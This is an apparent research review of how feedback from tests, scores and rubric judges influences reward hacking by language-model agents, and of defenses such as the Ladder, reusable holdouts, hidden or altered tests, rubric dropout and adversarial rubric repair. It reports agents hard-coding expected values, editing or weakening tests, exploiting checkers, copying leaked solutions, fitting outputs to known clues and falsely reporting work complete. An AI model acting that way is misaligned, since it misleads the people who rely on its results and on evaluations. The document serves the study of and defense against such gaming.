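No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rerun the checklist task with newer models. In the closest study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) put records of past actions and feedback into the prompts of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote these records by hand for 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each ending with a new request.

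In more than 60% of the cases, leading models repeated what had succeeded in the past, at the expense of the user or the company. For example, a model acting as a medical assistant reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The models never did this without the records. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least, so greater ability does not always mean more cheating.

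This shows that newer models still pick up shortcuts from feedback in their prompts, but the records already included successful uses of the shortcut. In the checklist task, the learner saw only failures until it tried the false report. Shao and colleagues therefore tested whether a model will follow a shortcut that has worked before, which is easier than discovering one on its own.

In the same study, Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, although its weights had not changed. A model's advice to itself can evidently affect its behaviour on very different tasks.

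Reinforcement learning for reasoning, as well as general ability, may help explain why the o1 models began cheating more readily than GPT-4o-mini. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that in four pairs of open models, the version with this training cheated between 32% and 170% more often than the version without it.

Giving models more room to reason when answering had a weaker and less consistent effect. In a task where a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, Claude models cheated less with more room to reason, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. So asking a model to reflect could also lead it to answer honestly.

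Newer models may not need a low reward to start cheating. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small grid games designed for safety research. Leading models earned high visible rewards in these games but did badly on hidden safety goals, without any training on them. If the same holds for the checklist, a current model might report "True" on its first attempt. Anyone rerunning the experiment would have to measure how often this happens before attributing any cheating to the feedback.

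## Coding agents that read test output and partial answers

The evaluator in the checklist task could return only two numbers. Coding agents, which are language models that write programs and run them with software tools, usually get much more information. Their evaluator is a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected value. The agent reads the outcomes and revises the program.

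### What a test run reveals

A test run can return a pass/fail verdict on the whole program, a count or list of the tests that passed, such as 17 out of 20, or failure messages that show the input, the expected value and the actual value. Agents often receive failure messages, which put part of the answer key in the prompt. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, the agent can run a script that reports on passed and failed tests, and it can open the file with the test cases. That file leaves out a random 30% of the original cases, up to ten. The agent doesn't know they exist, so they serve as a held-out check.

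Suppose the lantern shop charges 5 euros to ship a parcel of up to 2 kg, plus 2 euros for each further kilogram or part of one. An agent writes a function for the price and gets the message in the last line:

```
def shipping(kg):
    if kg <= 2:
        return 5
    return 5 + 2 * (kg - 2)
# shipping(3.5): expected 9, got 8.0
```

The price is too low by 1 euro, the amount the function charges for half a kilogram. A programmer can guess from this that the function should round up the extra weight, and can fix it by changing the last line. But the agent could also pass the test by adding a line that returns 9 whenever the weight is 3.5. A held-out test with a 4.5 kg parcel would expose this shortcut, because the function would still return 10 euros instead of 11.

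If the agent saw only the verdict "fail", it would not know which weight had failed or by how much, so both fixing the code and taking the shortcut of copying the expected value would be harder. A sentence such as "a started kilogram counts as a whole one" would make only the fix easier, because it explains the fault without giving a value to copy.

### Which messages lead to repairs

Several studies have compared such messages by how often the next version of the program works. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters often fixed errors when the message gave the exact location, such as an undefined variable on line 12, but rarely when it gave only an expected and an actual value. Revision did more harm than good unless the models stopped as soon as the tests passed, much as Huang and colleagues found for models that reviewed their own reasoning.

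Models seem to repair code better when feedback describes the general property a program violates than when it shows the expected and actual output. In *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025), a model got one attempt to repair a program. It saw either the failing input with the expected and actual output, or a description of the same failure as a violation of a general property. The property description led to more successful repairs on every benchmark.

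*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A reviewing model sent the learner a verdict with a written diagnosis, with code that generates a failing input, or with both. The diagnosis beat the failing input in ten of twelve settings, and adding the failing input to the diagnosis helped in only three, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The comparison is somewhat biased against failing inputs, because the reviewer supplied one in only 27% of reviews in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B and only 51% in the runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

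Test output still adds information that a diagnosis lacks. *FLARE* (2026) combined it with a prediction of which line was at fault. With the larger of two search budgets, 58% of LiveCodeBench problems were solved with test output alone, 55% with the predicted line alone and 65% with both. On BigCodeBench, the figures were 59%, 58% and 70%.

These studies varied how detailed the feedback was, but they counted successful repairs, not shortcuts. Their results suggest that the expected value, the part an agent can copy, is often not the most useful part of a feedback message for an honest repair.

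### The same loop with less information

No published experiment seems to have varied the detail of test feedback and measured deliberate cheating. The closest one measures overfitting, in which a program passes the tests used during its revision but fails others. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 449 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each one, a model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and, separately, a test based on the report. The projects' official tests were held out to check for overfitting.

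With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these (22%) failed the official check. For the other 220 requests, the model revised its patch for up to 15 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues tested this loop with three amounts of information and repeated it with GPT-4o. The table shows how many revised patches passed the generated test and, in brackets, how many of those also passed the official check.

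| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test, plus notes such as the suspicious line | 22 (8) | 22 (9) |
| The notes without the test | 18 (5) | 17 (5) |
| Only whether the test passed | 14 (6) | 16 (5) |

Across the two models, full feedback produced 44 patches that passed the generated test, and the bare verdict produced 30. Of these, 27 (61%) and 19 (63%) failed the official check. Full feedback therefore led to more good patches and more bad ones, in about the same proportion. With such small numbers, the differences could easily be due to chance. In a few cases the model had also changed the test, which the loop allowed.

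Most of the overfitting can occur without dishonesty. One request was to fix a bug in the web framework Django, which displayed stored JSON data in the wrong format. The revised patch passed the generated test, which contained one simple example. The official tests also included a value that is not valid JSON, which the patch displayed as a blank. The model had apparently not considered such values, and the generated test did not cover them.

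When Ahmed and colleagues let the loop use the official tests, far fewer of the patches that passed were faulty, 5.8% for Claude and 11.3% for GPT-4o. The drop is partly a result of the setup, since only the projects' older tests were left to find faults. Still, it fits the argument that what an evaluator fails to check matters at least as much as how fully it reports its results.

Fitting code to visible tests is common in larger systems too. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind the Qwen models reviewed coding runs from one of its models and found this behaviour in 30% of them. Runs that did this solved 52% of their tasks, compared with 60% for all runs, perhaps because agents resort to it on tasks they can't solve properly. The runs come from a training setting with a pass/fail reward, so they don't show how much feedback in a prompt adds to the behaviour.

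### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent fit a program to the tests by mistake or on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task. It includes two impossible versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. One version changes a single expected value, and the other adds a second test that requires a different result for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop if a test is wrong, so every pass is cheating.

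GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value. The models cheated in four ways: changing the tests, making comparisons always succeed, returning different results for repeated calls, and adding special cases for the tested inputs. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

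When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, they did as well on the solvable tasks as they had with full access, but some of the cheating remained, because an agent that can read an expected value can write it into its program. Hiding the tests removes both the expected values and the opportunity to edit the tests, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detailed feedback.

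Zhong and colleagues also compared a single submission with up to ten, telling the agent after each one which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, repeated submissions raised the share of solvable tasks that agents completed from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. The comparison changed both the number of tries and the feedback. The agents could read the tests from the start, so the messages after a failed submission added little information about what the evaluator required. The five-point rise in cheating probably comes from additional chances to cheat or from the pressure of repeated failure, the explanation Zhong and colleagues favour.

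Another of their results supports the idea that pressure leads agents to cheat. When agents could end the task by reporting that it needed a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The checklist task had no such option, so pressure may have caused some of the cheating there too. The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest.

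### Failure traces after a colleague's example

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, measured cheating by coding agents before and after the agents received failure messages. They first trained small models with reinforcement learning until the models passed tests by tampering with the test run. They then gave several of these models' programs to coding agents that hadn't had this training, describing the programs as a team's earlier solutions that had passed the automated grader. The programs were written for other tasks, so the agents could copy the method but not the answers.

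Each agent worked on 163 competition problems. If its first program for a problem failed, the agent received the full output of the test tool and could revise the program for up to eight rounds. A program counted as cheating if it contained one of three known tampering methods, passed the ordinary grader, and failed a stricter grader that the tampering could not affect.

The table shows results for agents that had seen ten programs from a cheating Qwen model. The last column gives the calculated probability that an agent would cheat at least once in eight independent tries if it cheated on each try at its first-attempt rate.

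| Agent | Cheated on the first attempt | Cheated in a later round, if the first attempt failed | Expected from eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4% | 4.4% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | over 99% |

Most agents had a much higher cheating rate after seeing failure messages than on their first attempt, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The first covers every problem, while the second covers only those on which the first program failed. This explains the odd result for Claude Opus 4.7, which usually cheated and passed on its first attempt, so its later rounds include only the few problems it had not yet passed.

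For most of these agents, extra tries alone could account for the increase. GPT-5.5 is the exception, with a rate about eight times as high as eight tries alone would produce. Its failed problems were probably the harder ones, where an agent has more reason to copy a colleague's trick, so the failure messages may not account for all of the excess. The result also varied considerably between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

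A second experiment by Hu and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because both cheating rates cover all the problems. The cheating Qwen model wrote a plan, and another agent turned it into a program. All 13 agents tested cheated on more problems when they could revise after test feedback than when they had one attempt, and their average cheating rate rose from 6.9% to 12.0%. As before, the agents received feedback and extra attempts together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

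In the control group, the plan came from a model that had not learnt to cheat. With test feedback and a fixed plan, 12 of the 13 agents never cheated, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 0.6% of the problems. When the planner could also revise its plan, the highest rate was 1.0%. Failure messages alone led to almost no tampering. They seem to have mattered mainly when the agent already had an example of a trick that worked. Shao and colleagues found something similar with records of past successes.

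These rates exclude programs that have the expected values written into them, which is the shortcut a failure message makes easiest. The stricter grader uses the same test inputs as the ordinary one, so these programs pass both. Every agent in the feedback rounds also received the full messages, with no comparison group that learnt only that its program had failed. The results therefore don't show whether the details in the messages matter or only the knowledge that the program failed.

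### What an audit of passing runs found

Runs on ordinary benchmarks show which shortcuts agents use when nobody has planted an example. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. The five benchmarks cover software repair, test writing, command-line work, online tool use and longer professional tasks.

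A program first marked suspicious actions in each run. A language model then judged whether the pass was legitimate, a second model challenged that judgment, and a third settled disagreements. The audit counts a pass as a violation only if evidence shows how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected its grade. An unsound pass without such evidence is labelled "unearned". As a check, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the models' labels matched theirs on all 31. The other eight runs are presumably the hard cases, so the match may overstate the method's accuracy.

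Violations included:

- using a reference solution found in a project's version history or online;
- writing expected values into a program;
- weakening tests, or running only those that pass;
- exploiting a flaw in the checker;
- inventing facts or the results of tool calls.

The first kind was by far the most common. Luo and colleagues found 84 cases of unauthorised use of solutions or hidden test data for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly on SWEBench Pro, where agents repair real software projects. On that benchmark, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's models, it rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The researchers don't attribute the recent drop to better behaviour, because conditions differed between runs, including whether agents could access the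 version history or the internet. In most of these cases, the agent got the answer from its working environment, not from feedback on its attempts.

In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. After viewing an image, it calculated a hash (a string of characters that a program derives from some data) using a constant it had made up, and the result began with those six characters. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agent had fitted its output to the characters it already knew.

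The match was very unlikely to be an accident. If the hash used the usual 16 symbols, an arbitrary constant would produce the right six characters about once in 16.8 million tries. But matching six characters would not satisfy a checker that compares the whole hash, so either the checker compared only the beginning, or the agent had found the right constant and the clue confirmed it. In the second case, the pass is less clearly undeserved.

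The audit describes the clue both as something the user disclosed and as partial feedback from the checker. If the clue was in the task from the start, the agent didn't need a feedback round to get it. A partial answer lets an agent check any number of guesses without submitting them. Six hexadecimal characters contain 24 bits, as much information as 24 perfectly informative pass/fail verdicts.

In another Terminal-Bench run, a score was all the feedback GPT-5.6 Sol needed to find a lucky result. It was improving a program that fights other programs in a simulator, and it had read in the simulator's code how the random starting conditions were set. It tried a series of versions that differed only in a meaningless detail, which changed the starting conditions, and kept one that did well. Three of the versions won 24, 40 and 23 games out of 100, which is not much more variation than luck would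 produce. If every version had a 30% chance of winning each game, the best of 30 versions would win about 39 games out of 100 on average. Like the leaderboard attack, this method selects for lucky results, and a written critique would not have helped.

The audit used existing runs, so it didn't vary the detail of the feedback or the number of tries. It also covered only passing runs, so it can't show how many agents tried a shortcut and failed.

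Seeing how the scorer works may affect whether agents cheat more than the messages it returns do. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The difference may be partly because the agents could see the scoring function in the first set.

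## Limiting what feedback reveals while keeping it useful

An evaluator that returned no feedback would give a learner no expected values to copy, but also nothing to learn from. Researchers have tried compromises that limit how much the evaluator reports, and others that change the evaluator so that knowing more about it does less harm. Most of the evidence comes from competitions, benchmarks and training, and few studies measure how much these protections slow learning.

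### Reporting fewer scores

The leaderboard attack works because every random answer sheet gets an exact score. Blum and Hardt propose a different reporting rule, the Ladder. The organisers choose a margin, say one percentage point. If a submission beats the contestant's best reported score by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A contestant who sees the old score knows that the submission was not clearly better, but not whether it was slightly better or much worse.

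With a margin of one point, the leaderboard can announce only about 100 improvements, however many submissions arrive. This cap leads to a guarantee. For $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, and ignoring constant factors, the best score on the leaderboard is with high probability within

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true accuracy of the best submission. With exact scores, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies that error by 32, but the Ladder's bound by only 1.26. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which leaves room for a better rule than theirs.

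Because a good margin is hard to choose in advance, they also give a version that calculates it from the data, as the standard error of the difference between two submissions. They adapted the leaderboard attack to this version, and the attacker's score still rose no more than chance would explain. When they applied it to the 1,785 submissions from the photo-quality contest, the rankings hardly changed.

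That replay doesn't measure how much the method would have hindered contestants, who had already written their submissions after seeing Kaggle's ordinary scores. The method could hinder learners a lot when there are few checks. Suppose an evaluator has 100 checks and two attempts differ on 20 of them, which makes the margin about 4.5 checks. A new attempt that gains 12 of the 20 and loses 8 is four checks better, but the learner sees the old score and may abandon a real improvement. The guarantee is also weak at this scale, since the formula gives 28 percentage points for ten rounds and 100 checks.

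The Ladder does make blind spots harder to find. In the example with eight checked features out of 64, a learner that includes all 64 at once scores 8 out of 8 and then learns nothing more, because the Ladder returns 8 for every shorter description, whether or not a checked feature is missing. A learner that starts with one feature and adds one per round can still identify the checklist, but may need 63 rounds, compared with at most 31 with ordinary scores.

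A model can extract information from its scores faster by running copies in parallel. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data the Ladder algorithm needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. An evaluator that lets 50 copies of a model pool their scores would therefore need about 50 times as many checks for the same guarantee.

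### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider analysts who use training data freely and check their results on a separate holdout set. Analysts tend to check against the same holdout set many times and gradually overfit to it. The paper proposes that they access the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the analyst's result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added.

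A learner whose improvements are real therefore gets full information from the training data and hardly any from the holdout set. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout cases, $n$, as long as the learner overfits no more than about $n^2$ times.

Another of their arguments gives a simple way to budget feedback. If everything the learner has heard about the holdout cases amounts to $b$ bits, it has seen one of at most $2^b$ possible histories. The chance that its final answer scores better on the holdout set than it deserves, by more than $\tau$, is then at most

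$$2^b\, e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

With 1,000 holdout cases, the chance that the holdout score overstates the learner's true accuracy by more than 10 percentage points is at most about two in a million after ten pass/fail verdicts and 0.2% after 20. Ten exact scores, each with 1,001 possible values, contain up to 100 bits, which is too many for this bound to guarantee anything. With only 100 cases, the bound is 14% even before the learner receives any feedback.

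If most verdicts are the same, a fixed information budget allows more of them. Twenty verdicts, of which at most two are "overfitted", have only 211 possible histories, so together they reveal fewer than 8 bits.

### Different checks for feedback and grading

Only feedback that depends on the holdout cases uses up this budget. An evaluator can therefore write long critiques about one set of checks and grade the work on another. Coding benchmarks already come close to this. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. In many steps, the agent can run public checks as it works, but most tasks grade it on different, hidden cases.

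Hidden cases are harder to arrange when a standard's official tests are public, because an agent could write the expected outputs into its program. Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade on altered copies of these tests. For the Ethereum blockchain, for example, they change gas limits (caps on computation) and account balances. A program that follows the specification should pass both versions, but one that only stores the original outputs should fail the altered tests. In tasks about speed, the grader generates its inputs only when it runs.

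They do not compare results with and without the altered tests, so it is unclear how many shortcuts these tests catch. The drawback of hiding tests is clearer. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout program that passed every public test but sized floating elements incorrectly. Two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

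In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Only 12% of failed steps came close to the time limit, so many agents could have continued if they had known something was wrong. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench had a similar drawback.

An evaluator could recover some of the lost speed by telling the agent after each attempt whether any hidden test still fails. By the calculation above, ten such verdicts hardly weaken a check with 1,000 cases. Agents can also find feedback elsewhere. On a task about the encryption protocol TLS, a Claude Opus 5.5 run passed after it built an existing conformance test program from the local package registry and fixed the bugs it revealed.

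When the evaluator is a language model, separate checks may not be enough. The judge that grades the final work should also start in a new conversation, because the essay judge's ratings seem to have drifted as its conversation continued.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric each time

For open-ended answers, which have no expected outputs to alter, an evaluator can vary which criteria it scores. The evidence for this comes from training, where a judge's rubric scores serve as the reward.

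In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and used three stronger models to check the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. The share of the judge's newly accepted medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

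The better judge solved only part of the problem. With the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

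Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% was for correctness or for leaving something out. Listing what belongs in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. These preferences are the three models' own, since no human readers compared the answers.

*Rubric Dropout* addresses criteria that a model learns to satisfy through shortcuts, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary that counts as "well organised". At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria from the score, always keeping at least three, so the summary raises the score only some of the time.

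The table gives results for Qwen3-8B both without dropout and with about half of the criteria removed. A stronger judge scored the answers on benchmarks outside the training data.

| Training | Best outside score | Average outside score late in training | Score on the training rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Medical, half removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
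| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science, half removed | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

Dropout did not visibly slow training, since the runs reached about the same best score, but it did slow the decline in score after that peak. On the medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

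These figures are stronger evidence for stopping early. Without dropout, the science model's best score was 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. That score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 30 measurements, but luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so dropout may be most useful when nobody can afford regular checks with it.

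Most settings also had only one run. With a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, training with 50% dropout scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run showed a gain.

The researchers also removed similarly worded criteria together, since a near-copy of a removed criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. If two criteria test the same thing and each is removed independently with a probability of 50%, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing them as a pair raises this to 50%. Removing similar criteria together did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

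The effect would be different for a learner with fixed weights, because earlier critiques stay in its prompt. Suppose the evaluator with the hidden checklist has a 50% chance of naming each missing feature. The learner would see all eight features after 4.4 rounds on average, instead of after one. The omissions would therefore slow useful information and information about the evaluator equally. The learner would also be less sure that an unmentioned feature doesn't count, since the evaluator might have skipped it.

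Scores would also be harder to use, because a 6 on one set of criteria and a 5 on another don't show which attempt was better. In training, the program avoids this by scoring 16 answers to the same prompt on the same criteria. An evaluator in a conversation usually has only one new attempt per round, so it would have to score the earlier ones again to compare them. Dropout also can't penalise errors that no criterion covers, a problem Mahmoud and colleagues found even with a good judge.

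### Attacking the rubric before using it

Missing criteria require a better rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the gaps before training starts. Their method works in rounds:

1. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion in the current rubric but contains a serious defect.
2. The program checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
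3. A model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

The loop ends after three rounds in a row without a change, or after seven rounds in total. In one example, the question is about the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, while the repaired rubric also catches the wrong continent.

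The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of the pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them, the figure was 71.7%. Writing out the answer seems to matter because the program can then check whether the attack works.

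Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, and their lead held after correction for length and formatting. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since the researchers did not track the gap between the rubric score and a stronger judge's score during training.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own graders. In a task about encryption software, they submitted a program that stored its outputs and returned them whenever an input was repeated. The program made one function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

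This approach need not slow the learner, because the extra work happens before the first attempt. But it requires more model calls, and if the judge that confirms the defects makes a mistake, that mistake can end up in the rubric. The method also misses any gaps that the attacking model doesn't find.

Repaired rubrics need some care when critiques are based on them. Yang and colleagues want each criterion to state the facts needed to check it, but they use the rubric only to score answers. In a conversation, an evaluator that quoted such a criterion would give the learner the answer.

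### Critiques about the purpose of the task

An evaluator could also explain the purpose of the work without revealing its checks. In the earlier lantern example, it would write that a buyer cannot tell whether the lantern will last a night, without mentioning that it checks for battery life. This is a proposal, not an established method.

Learning may slow only slightly if the purpose is specific enough, as the successful program repairs from property descriptions suggest. But a learner could waste several rounds on a vague purpose.

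Withholding the checks does not make them safe, however. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning with a rubric. In both, a larger model that had the rubric taught a learner that never saw it. In one, the learner trained on the teacher's complete answers. In the other, the learner wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

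After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search found claims of meeting the requirements in 75.2% of answers from the model trained on complete answers, compared with 1.7% for the other model. One answer included a statement that it met the rubric criteria. When the same judge regraded such answers with instructions to give no credit for these claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40, while the other's stayed at 0.89. The first model had found a weakness in the judge without reading the criteria, probably helped by teacher answers written to satisfy them. Hiding the wording of the criteria would not have prevented this, because the judge rewarded the claims.

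A critique about the purpose can also reveal the checks indirectly. If the evaluator mentions the buyer's night only when the battery life is missing and never complains about a missing weight, the learner can infer that battery life earns points and weight doesn't. To prevent this, a critic who has never seen the checklist could write the comments. That critic would also ask for things that earn no points, so the learner's score might rise more slowly than the quality of its work.

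If the comments conflict with the score, the learner may follow the score, as the strongest model did in the checklist task. It may therefore be better to keep the score out of the prompt, or to report it only under a rule like the Ladder's.

An experiment could test this proposal by giving one group of learners only scores, a second group critiques that quote the failed checks, and a third group critiques from someone who knows only the task's purpose. A held-out check would measure how many rounds each group needs to reach a given quality and how often it drops features that nobody checks.
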